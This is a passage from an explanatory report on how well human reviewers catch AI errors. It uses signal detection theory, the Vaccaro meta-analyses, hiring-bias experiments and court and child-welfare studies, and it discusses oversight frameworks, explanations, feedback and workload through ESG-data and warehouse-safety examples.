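Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from background noise, covers both missed errors and false alarms. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who check AI. A reviewer's sensitivity is their ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones. Their response bias is how readily they report an error, given the same evidence. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that measuring accuracy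 alone can hide a change in how much evidence people require before they report an error.

Let *d* be the share of the AI's errors that a reviewer catches and corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula:

sensitivity = *z*(*d*) − *z*(*f*),

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 5% of correct outputs has a sensitivity of 0.25 − (−1.65) = 1.90. If the employer complains about the wrong overrides, the reviewer can demand stronger evidence and reduce them to 2%. With the same sensitivity, however, the share of errors caught falls to about 44%. To keep catching 60%, the reviewer has to become better at telling right from wrong, perhaps with more time, knowledge or information.

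### When review lowers the error rate

If *e* is the AI's error rate, the error rate after review is

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

The first term is the errors the reviewer misses, and the second is the errors the reviewer adds. Review lowers the error rate only if the errors removed, *ed*, exceed the errors added, (1 − *e*)*f*.

Suppose a model produces 10,000 figures and 5% of them, or 500, are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors removes 300 and leaves 200. If the reviewer also overrides 5% of the 9,500 correct figures, that adds 475 errors and the total rises to 675, or 6.75%, so the company has paid for a review that made its data worse. If the reviewer overrides only 2% of the correct figures, that adds 190 errors and the total falls to 390, or 3.9%. Review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer overrides less than about 3.2% of the correct figures.

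Participants in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment added more errors than they removed. The model's direct answer was wrong in 192 cases, and participants got 72 of those right, so *d* was 37.5%. Their overall accuracy implies that they answered incorrectly in about 18% of the cases where the model was right. They removed errors equal to about 9% of all answers and added about 13%, so the error rate rose from 25% to 29%.

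In Beck and colleagues' experiment, a single difficult item raised *f*. 79% of people rejected one of the three correct figures, which came from a BlackBerry report. It looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with the two accepted ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Because it was one of only three correct figures, that item alone puts *f* at 26% or more.

The test is harder to pass when the AI is more accurate, because the reviewer has fewer errors to fix and more correct outputs that they could wrongly change. The table shows the break-even point for a reviewer who always catches 60% of the errors.

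| AI's error rate | Break-even *f* | Wrong overrides the reviewer can afford |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.7% | 1 in 15 correct outputs |
| 5% | 3.2% | 1 in 32 |
| 1% | 0.6% | 1 in 165 |
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 1 in 1,665 |

In practice *d* probably falls too, because people miss more errors when errors are rare, and the remaining ones may be harder to spot. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a psychology magazine article, discusses how often doctors who are right 80% of the time could tell when a system that is right 90% of the time has made a mistake. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that people override good systems because they underestimate them and want to contribute.

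The formula treats every override as replacing the output. If the analyst can only send a doubtful figure to a colleague, a wrong override may take a few minutes and add no error. The formula also gives all errors equal weight, which is a poor starting point for safety, though a reasonable one for a database.

### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

If one kind of error is more serious than the other, the test can account for this by multiplying each side by a weight for the error concerned. Suppose the 10,000 outputs are now statements that nobody in an aisle is in danger, and 500 of them are wrong. A safety officer reviews the footage with the same *d* of 60% and *f* of 5%. The review reduces misses from 500 to 200 but adds 475 false alarms, so total errors rise to 675. But if a miss is 20 times as serious as a false alarm, the weighted total falls from 10,000 to 4,475, and the review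 is clearly worth having.

How much evidence the officer should require also depends on how bad each kind of error is. According to the formula in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad and 5% of outputs are wrong, the officer should override only when the evidence is at least 19 times as likely to appear with a wrong output as with a correct one. If 1% are wrong, the ratio rises to 99. If 5% are wrong and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the ratio falls to about one, so the officer should act on quite weak evidence. However, people who receive too many false alarms may stop responding to them.

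The supervisor with the tablet has a different job, which is to review alerts. Dismissing a false alert spares somebody an interruption, but dismissing a true one turns a correct output into a miss. Suppose the supervisor dismisses 90% of the week's 198 false alerts and 10% of its 95 true ones. The number of errors among the alerts falls from 198 to about 29. But if one miss is as harmful as 20 interruptions, the nine or ten new misses do as much harm as about 190 interruptions, while the dismissals prevent only 178. In this example, the site would be slightly safer acting on every alert, provided that people kept taking the alerts seriously.

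## Does human review improve decisions?

In experiments, people with AI advice make better decisions on average than people without it, but worse decisions than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better at the task. Whether human review is worthwhile therefore depends on what the organisation would do without it and on how good its reviewers are compared with the AI.

### Two comparisons

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the best-known evidence, combining the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people and the AI performed separately and together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person received the AI's output and made the final decision, much as the ESG analyst and the warehouse supervisor do.

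The experiments covered everything from medical images to fake reviews, so the researchers converted their results to a common scale called Hedges' *g*. Apart from a small correction for experiments with few participants, it is

*g* = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation of the scores.

The standard deviation measures how much scores typically vary. If analysts check 100 figures each and their scores have a standard deviation of 10, a *g* of −0.23 means the combination gets 2.3 fewer figures right, on average, than the comparison.

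Across the 370 effect sizes that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, combinations of humans and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). They did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74). In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, for example, people got 55% right on their own and 69% with the AI's advice, but the AI alone got 73%.

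The first comparison suits an organisation that can choose between people, software and a combination. An ESG data provider could have analysts extract every figure by hand, publish the model's figures unchecked, or have analysts review them, so it should compare all three. The second suits an organisation that must keep a person in charge for legal or ethical reasons and only wants to know whether AI helps that person. In the warehouse, nobody can watch every aisle all day, so the practical choice is between recording every alert as a breach and having the supervisor confirm each one first.

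The first comparison is also slightly unfair to the combination. Luck may have helped whichever of the two did better, and researchers learn which one that was only after the experiment, whereas an employer has to choose beforehand.

### Who is better at the task alone?

The average combines opposite results. People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

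In another task from the hotel-review study, people identified birds in photographs, with the same screen layout and an AI that was again right 73% of the time. People were right 81% of the time on their own and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. They did not test this explanation, but it fits both results. Someone who knows birds can see that the AI has mistaken a crow for a raven, but most people don't know what a fake review looks like.

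The type of task mattered too. Combining people and AI reduced performance when people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27) and seemed to improve it when people created something, such as text or an image (*g* = 0.19, though this was not statistically significant). Approving or rejecting a figure is a choice from a fixed set. Whether the AI explained its output or stated its confidence made no significant difference.

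These averages are poor forecasts for any one workplace. Results varied widely between experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the tasks researchers study may not reflect how organisations use AI.

### Experiments with newer models

The AI in those experiments is now old, and most of it was not generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Recchia and colleagues note that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro's team looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have suggested that the problem was fading.

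Newer evidence gives little support to that hope. In October 2026, the same team published an analysis restricted to generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35, from −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure is based on only 171 effect sizes, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. Without the most unusual experiments, the loss shrinks to −0.20.

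In the newer analysis, people gained a lot from AI when the AI was the stronger partner, but not when people were stronger. When people are better than the AI, a combination that outperforms them also outperforms the AI, so this result casts some doubt on the gain of 0.46 found in 2024. The newer analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as ideas to test in future experiments, since studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. They also checked only small samples of what the agents had read.

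Stronger models leave fewer errors for people to correct. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and to online participants who could not see its answers. The questions covered specialist knowledge, fact-finding, long documents and the detection of deception. On 952 test questions, the model got 68.9% right, and the participants' majority answer was right on 49.9%. The researchers then used the model's answer when its confidence was high enough and the participants' answers otherwise. This got 69.3% right, 0.4 percentage points more than the model alone.

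People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a rule that always picked the correct answer of the two would have reached only about 78%. The actual rule achieved hardly any of that gain, because the model's confidence was often as high when it was wrong as when it was right. An ESG data provider that sends only "low-confidence" figures to its analysts could have the same problem.

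Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from people adopting the model's correct answers. A reviewer's job is to catch incorrect ones, and on questions the model got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, too little to rule out chance.

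Experts can also struggle to judge when an AI system is wrong. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, after the researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. Replacing every rating they disagreed with would have reduced the number of errors only if the AI was wrong more than about 19% of the time. The experts also seldom acted on their doubts, revising their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

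The most encouraging recent result comes from *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), which analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Working alone, people got 55.5% right and OpenAI's GPT-4o got 71%. When people could discuss the questions with GPT-4o, their accuracy rose by an estimated 24 percentage points, and they did better than the model alone. Even a much weaker model, which got only 39% right by itself, raised their accuracy by about 16 points. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve.

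Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received advice and an explanation from an AI but could not reply. People who received the advice did worse than people working alone on every question the AI got wrong. Riedl and Weidmann conclude that the gains in the first dataset came from the conversation.

This difference matters because most review resembles the second experiment. The supervisor gets a still image and a label, and cannot question the software. An analyst could ask a language model where else the report mentions contractors' deaths, and might find the footnote that way. But conversation does not guarantee success, since the people who questioned GPT-3.5 in Recchia and colleagues' experiment finished four points below the model. Riedl and Weidmann's participants were also solving problems with the AI, not approving hundreds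 of finished answers.

### Can reviewers stop discrimination?

Organisations also use reviewers to prevent unfair decisions. Two large experiments tested whether people notice and correct an AI system that favours one group over another.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a 2023 experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times.

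The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay or keep money lent to them. The professionals saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and earned more if a person they chose had done many sums or repaid a lot.

About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The researchers told both AI groups which model they had, and warned the generic group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

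The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one. They didn't follow either very often. Even when a model clearly recommended one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always accepting the model's recommendation, and as a group they earned no more with AI than without it.

The recommendations still changed who was chosen. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. This preference disappeared when they used the fair model and became a preference for men when they used the generic model. The generic model also made them less likely to choose Italians. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because the professionals' own preferences still influenced their choices.

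Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is good. These professionals overrode nearly half of the recommendations, but they overrode the discriminatory model no more often than the fair one, so a high override rate is weak evidence that reviewers are catching errors.

The experiment's stakes were small, a few euros per person, and adding up numbers is a narrow measure of a job applicant. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports, from interviews with 13 of the professionals, that professionals often put their company's interests before fairness, which may affect decisions more at work than in an experiment. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

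In the other experiment, people followed biased recommendations much more closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to screen résumés for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, so that the researchers could discard rounds in which the participant was not paying attention.

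The researchers simulated the AI, which let them control its bias. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates. When the recommendations were moderately biased, imitating the bias of real language models, participants' choices closely matched them. For example, when the AI favoured White candidates for well-paid jobs in about 74% of cases, participants favoured them in 75%. When it recommended only White candidates for those jobs, participants favoured them 90% of the time. Participants favoured non-White candidates about as often when the AI recommended only non-White candidates.

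The AI influenced even participants who rated its recommendations as low quality. They were 44.6 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates for well-paid jobs when the AI recommended only non-White ones. Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status before screening candidates seemed to reduce stereotyped choices by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

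The participants were not professional recruiters, and the researchers had to exclude some rounds in which they had set the wrong proportions of recommendations. The task also gave people little reason to disagree with the AI, because the four candidates were equally good. Any choice was defensible, and participants lost nothing by following the AI. The professionals in the European experiment resisted more, perhaps because their applicants differed from one another and they had money at stake.

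Both experiments show a limit of checking one output at a time. A shortlist that favours White candidates can look reasonable on its own, and the bias becomes obvious only when somebody counts the choices across many shortlists. Similarly, an ESG model might overlook contractors' deaths more often in reports from one country, and an analyst who checks each figure against its source page may never notice the pattern. A supervisor may also fail to notice if the vest detector works less well in one aisle or on one shift.

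### Child-welfare staff and the faulty scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see how experienced staff respond to wrong risk scores in real cases. Staff on the county's child abuse and neglect hotline decide which reports to investigate, or "screen in". From August 2016, a tool gave them risk scores from 1 to 20 and labelled the highest-risk cases "mandatory", which meant they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

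The tool misread some of its input data, so some scores were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the decisions in 11,802 cases.

Staff corrected many of the underestimates. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. If staff had blindly accepted the score, these two rates would have been the same. Later decisions by the social workers who visited the families support the staff's judgement. The county provided services in more than half of the underestimated cases that staff screened in, compared with 15% of the other cases in that range.

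The evidence is weaker for overestimates. Staff screened in 66% of all cases with a mandatory label and 57% of those the tool had labelled by mistake. They screened in the mislabelled cases less often, but still investigated most of them. At lower scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that staff corrected overestimates.

Most of the errors were small, and "correct" here means the score the model would have given with the right data, which does not necessarily lead to the right decision about a child. The researchers also could not vary the conditions to find out why staff did so well. They think it helped that staff heard the call and could look up the family's records, which gave them information that did not depend on the score, and that staff had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed.

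The staff apparently corrected individual cases without discovering the fault. The tool displayed only the final score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have spotted the problem if the tool had also shown the data behind the score, but they also see a risk that staff would then have trusted that summary and stopped looking at the original records.

### Judges and risk scores

Many American courts give judges a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a crime if released before trial. In a 2019 experiment, the computer scientists Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people to predict defendants' behaviour. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, reports that participants who saw an algorithm's prediction were more accurate than those who didn't, but significantly less accurate than the algorithm. The advice also affected predictions differently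 for Black and White high-risk defendants. Vaccaro's later analysis found the same pattern in accuracy.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concluded from that experiment and others like it that people are bad at deciding when to depart from an algorithm. Later evidence shows that real judges differ a great deal in how well they do this, so the conclusion is too general.

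A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, found that an algorithm's recommendations did not make judges' bail decisions more accurate. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 hearings. In about half of them, chosen at random, the judge received a recommendation to demand bail money or release the defendant without it. Judges' decisions differed from the algorithm's recommendation in about 30% of cases when they did not see it and about 25% when they did. The algorithm alone would have done worse than the judges, mainly by demanding bail from people who would have caused no trouble. Automating these decisions because judges often disagreed with the algorithm would therefore have made them worse.

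In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found the opposite in a large city in the mid-Atlantic region of the United States. Comparing judges with an algorithm is difficult because nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released, and because a strict judge sees less misconduct simply by releasing fewer people. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, which let the researchers estimate how detained defendants would have behaved. To account for differences in strictness, they compared each judge with the algorithm at the same rate of release.

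On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% could have done better by choosing at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm, but they were only about six of the 62 judges studied, so what distinguishes them is uncertain.

These better judges were no more experienced than the others, and they overrode the algorithm about as often and for similar defendants. They seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also relied too much on an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct. They became stricter after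 hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent crime while on release, even though that case was irrelevant to the defendant before them.

Overrides can affect some groups more than others. In Kentucky, judges overrode recommendations for release more often for Black defendants than for similar White defendants, which widened the racial gap in releases. But in Virginia, following a sentencing tool would have meant longer sentences for young people, and judges prevented some of these by departing from the tool's recommendations. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) cites both cases.

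The court studies give little sign that judges accept scores without thinking. *Man and machine* finds no evidence of over-reliance and notes that the influence of the recommendations in Virginia declined over time. Judges may be unusual, though, because they have high status, a strong tradition of independence and the legal power to decide, none of which a shift supervisor has when a manager counts dismissed alerts.

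### What carries over to safety and ESG?

None of these studies measured how safety officers or professional ESG analysts perform when they review AI output. The experiment by Beck and colleagues came closest, but the people who checked emissions figures from company reports were online workers. Any estimate for the two invented cases has to be based on their similarity to the jobs researchers have studied.

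| | Child-welfare staff | ESG analyst | Warehouse supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information besides the AI's output | The call and the family's records | The company's report | The aisle, if somebody gets there in time |
| What can reveal a mistake later | A social worker's visit, if staff screen the case in | A complaint by the company or a customer | An accident, or a worker disputing an alert |
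| Cost of a wrong override | An ignored child or a needless investigation | A wrong figure in the database | An unprotected worker |

The child-welfare staff could correct the score because they had a separate source of information. An analyst checking an extracted injury rate has a better one, because the page it came from normally shows whether the figure is correct. There is therefore good reason to expect review of extracted figures to help more than Vaccaro's average suggests. This advantage doesn't apply to estimated figures and blank fields, which have no such page.

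The supervisor usually sees only the image that the software has already analysed. In a clear image, a person can probably tell a carton from a missing vest better than the software can, which would make the task more like identifying birds than spotting fake reviews. The supervisor may do no better than the software when the image is dark or partly blocked.

Employers can test whether their staff or the model is more accurate at a task. A data provider, for example, can give analysts a sample of reports without the model's figures, then compare both sets of answers with figures that a careful second team has agreed on. If the model makes fewer errors than the analysts, the research suggests that asking them to approve every value could make the database worse. Their time would be better spent on the fields where they are still more accurate. The test needs repeating with each new model,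 because analysts who were more accurate than the old model may not be more accurate than its replacement.

Reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's 2024 results. Most of the experiments were not designed to help people learn. Results were somewhat better in those that told participants the correct outcomes, though the evidence is tentative. Ordinary work may provide even less feedback. A supervisor can dismiss a hundred genuine alerts about missing vests without anyone getting hurt, and may then conclude that the alerts don't matter.

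High stakes do not seem to be enough to make people review well. The judges in Angelova and colleagues' study were deciding whether people went to jail, and most of them still did worse than the algorithm. Professionals with real cases may be more careful than participants in experiments, who risk a few euros at most, and the child-welfare staff perhaps were.

What counts as an improvement depends on the stakes. Most of these studies measure average performance, which can treat a false alarm and a miss as equally bad. A safety review that catches missed dangers but raises more false alarms could therefore score worse and still be worth having.

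Expertise is harder to judge. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff hired after the tool was introduced would correct its scores as well as those who were there before it, and the same doubt applies to analysts who have never extracted figures by hand. Yet years of experience did not distinguish good judges from bad ones. An employer therefore cannot identify its best reviewers by seniority, or by how often they disagree with the software. The best may be the analysts who read the footnotes, but to find out, the employer has to check a sample of each person's overrides against the correct answers.

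## What makes human review more effective?

People review AI output best when they have information the AI did not use, time to consider it, the power to act, and a way to find out later whether they were right. Experiments have measured how explanations, confidence scores and similar aids affect accuracy. Fewer studies examine reviewing as an everyday job, and most of these record what reviewers think of the work.

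### Two layers and three kinds of oversight

Gaube and colleagues offer a framework for planning oversight that grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. They separate the work an AI system does from overseeing it. The task layer contains the task, the AI system, the people who use it and the organisation's rules for the work. The oversight layer contains the people who watch the task layer for risks, along with their goals, tools and rules. One person can belong to both layers. For example, a radiologist who uses software to read a scan works in the task layer, but moves into the oversight layer when they override the software's finding and report a pattern of errors.

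The framework distinguishes at least three kinds of oversight. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind | What the overseers do | Warehouse camera | ESG database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Correct or stop single outputs before they cause harm | The supervisor dismisses a wrong alert or stops the forklifts | The analyst corrects a figure before customers see it |
| Systemic | Look for patterns across many outputs, then change the system or the work | The safety manager finds that one camera misses vests after dark and improves the lighting | The head of data finds that the model skips footnotes and stops using it for deaths at work |
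| Compliance | Enforce laws, contracts and promises | Someone outside the shift checks that managers don't time breaks with the footage | A compliance officer checks that the provider corrects errors as promised |

Most research on reviewers' mistakes concerns real-time oversight. Systemic oversight can reveal problems that can't be seen in a single case, such as a bias that runs through many shortlists.

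Gaube and colleagues also describe three increasingly demanding ways oversight can be effective. In a handover, a person takes control when the AI fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, a person finds wrong outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, people override wrong outputs and trust right ones well enough that people and AI together outperform either alone. Synergy is hard to achieve, as Vaccaro's results show, and an organisation may not need it. The warehouse needs a handover plan so that somebody patrols the aisle when a camera breaks, and error detection before an alert goes on a worker's record.

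The framework includes a template for recording who monitors what, who may intervene and how. Gaube and colleagues tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave problems to the other. These trials tested whether the template was useful for planning, not whether it reduced errors.

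### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer needs four things to reduce risk:

- **Causal power** is the ability to change the system or its effects. An overseer with a broken stop button has none.
- **Epistemic access** is enough knowledge to recognise a risk and choose a suitable response.
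- **Self-control** is the ability to decide on an action and carry it out. People lose it when they are exhausted, or when the job is so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it.
- **Fitting intentions** mean that the overseer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other people's interests.

This is a philosophical argument supported by psychological research, and an employer can use it as a checklist without accepting every detail. It helps employers avoid the wrong remedy. For example, more training would not have helped Ofqual's advisory group, because the group lacked causal power.

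The warehouse supervisor may lack the fourth condition without being a bad person, because the supervisor has to keep orders moving and stopping the forklifts delays them. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a manager who must choose the best job candidates and also correct an unfair hiring system. Giving the decision to someone with no output target would remove the supervisor's conflict, as would not counting delays from safety stops against the supervisor's targets.

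Sterz and colleagues also warn that a duty to justify decisions can backfire. If reviewers have to file a report whenever they override the AI, they may approve outputs they doubt. An employer could reduce this pressure by also asking reviewers to justify a random sample of their approvals.

### Explanations and confidence scores

An explanation can improve decisions on one task but not on another. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments. In the first, 27 people worked out the missing panel in visual pattern puzzles. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer and was 49% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

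The second experiment, with 100 people and similar puzzles, compared the AI's answer alone with three additions: a written explanation, a heat map of the parts of the image that influenced the AI, and a probability for each possible answer. None of the additions improved accuracy significantly.

In the third experiment, 80 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and those who saw explanations of the AI's answers did much better. The AI was right on 60% of the questions. People who saw only its answer got 48.5% right, while those who also saw an explanation written by ChatGPT-5 got 72.5%. The group with explanations corrected 47.5% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 27.5% in the group without them. Each group had only 20 people, and even the best group left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

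Explanations may have worked better for the logic questions because people can check a verbal argument by reading it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in all, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments and adds a second requirement, that explanations give people useful information they do not already have. Explanations helped people detect deceptive texts but helped little in judging whether a text was positive or negative, because for that task they contained hardly any such information.

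A fluent explanation can also make people more likely to agree with the AI without improving their decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model appeared to make people rely more on the AI, but average accuracy did not improve. Persuasive explanations also slowed people down, and fewer of those who read them outperformed the AI. By contrast, the October 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI in experiments that included explanations, but those experiments may have differed from the others in other ways too.

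The best explanation for the ESG analyst is probably the passage from the report, shown next to the model's figure. The analyst can check it quickly without relying on the model's account of its own reasoning. For the supervisor, a five-second clip or a view from a second camera could show the vest behind the carton. A heat map of the image would add little, because it shows the same pixels again.

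Showing people the AI's confidence has also had mixed results. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), people working alone made just over 31 correct classifications on average. Seeing the AI's decision did not raise this significantly, but seeing its confidence as well raised it to about 33. In the LSAT experiment, people who saw the AI's probabilities did no better than those who saw only its answer.

A confidence score can only help if it tends to be lower when the AI is wrong, which was hardly true of the model that Xu and colleagues tested. A data provider can check this by grouping past figures according to the model's confidence. If the model is 90% confident in each of 1,000 figures, about 900 of them should be right.

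Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, a different way to use uncertainty. The system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has one answer, the system uses it, and if there are several, a person chooses among them. In research they cite, this made decisions more accurate on certain tasks. In the ESG database, the model might offer both 1.2 and 1.3 as the injury rate. The analyst would then check which figure is in the column for the right year, which is a clearer task than approving a plausible 1.3.

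### Judging first and learning the outcome

Reviewers can avoid being influenced by the AI's answer if they give their own before seeing it. This is one form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept an output. According to *AI Watchdog*, cognitive forcing has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations when people make one-off decisions. But in a study of 373 people who assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three cognitive forcing measures failed, particularly among participants less inclined to think hard.

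Some forcing measures also work better than others. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested ways to make people question an AI's plan for a writing task. Making them examine the plan's assumptions reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance without increasing mental effort. Combining two exercises did not necessarily help more.

If analysts must extract every figure themselves before seeing the model's, the model saves them no time. This method makes more sense for a sample of figures, where the analysts' independent answers also provide an estimate of the model's error rate. For the remaining figures, the screen could prompt analysts to check the assumptions that cause the least visible errors: the year, the unit, and whether the figure covers the whole company.

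The evidence on outcome feedback (telling people the right answer after each case) is promising but indirect. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, first posted in December 2025 and revised in August 2026, found that participants received this feedback in only 10 of the 74 studies behind Vaccaro's 2024 results. The table compares people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone, on the same scale as before. A positive number means the combination did better.

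| Experiments | Effect (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| With feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| With explanations but no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Explanations were associated with worse results when people never learned whether the AI had been right, and perhaps with better results when they did. This may be because feedback teaches people which explanations to believe. But the last row comes from only 24 results, and none of the studies assigned feedback at random, so something else about those experiments may explain the difference.

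Feedback works best when it is prompt and accurate. ESG analysts can get feedback within days if a colleague rechecks some of their decisions. The supervisor gets little feedback from ordinary work, so the employer has to arrange it, for example by sending someone to check the aisle straight after some of the alerts.

### Training, workload and second reviewers

Sterz and colleagues recommend training that exposes people to the system's actual mistakes, and they cite research in which this helped people spot such mistakes later. They also note that the benefits of training and of confidence scores seem inconsistent across studies. A sensible course for ESG analysts would use real past errors, including those involving footnotes and figures that cover only one factory. Gaube and colleagues add that organisations have to keep investing in expertise. Analysts who extract data from a few reports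 by hand each month stay in practice and also check the model.

Workload limits should be based on how long a proper check takes. If each check takes two minutes instead of 30 seconds, reviewing the 293 weekly alerts in the earlier warehouse example takes nearly ten hours. The employer can then add staff or reduce the number of alerts, for instance by sending one alert per person instead of one per sighting. Asking the supervisor to work faster only turns the check into a formality. Gaube and colleagues warn of the same result when productivity targets reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly.

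A second reviewer does not automatically help either, since it matters how the two opinions are combined. Suppose a second, equally good reviewer joins the one in the earlier example, who caught 60% of the 500 errors in 10,000 figures and wrongly overrode 2% of the correct ones. If their mistakes are independent, the results are:

| Arrangement | Original errors left | Errors added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
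| No review | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| One reviewer | 200 | 190 | 390 |
| Two reviewers, either can override | 80 | 376 | 456 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to override | 320 | 4 | 324 |

Letting either reviewer override a figure leaves this database worse than using one reviewer does, because it has so many correct figures that a reviewer could wrongly change. If a missed error is 20 times as harmful as a wrong override, as it might be in safety, the same arrangement is the best of the four.

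Real reviewers are less independent than this. Both may miss the same difficult errors, and the second may simply trust the first. They should therefore work without seeing each other's answers, and somebody has to be responsible for settling disagreements.

### What reviewers say about the work

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) found in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* that people overseeing an AI can end up redoing its work. They ran four workshops with 12 psychologists and computer scientists, all with experience marking student work. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking every answer again and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt useless or bored.

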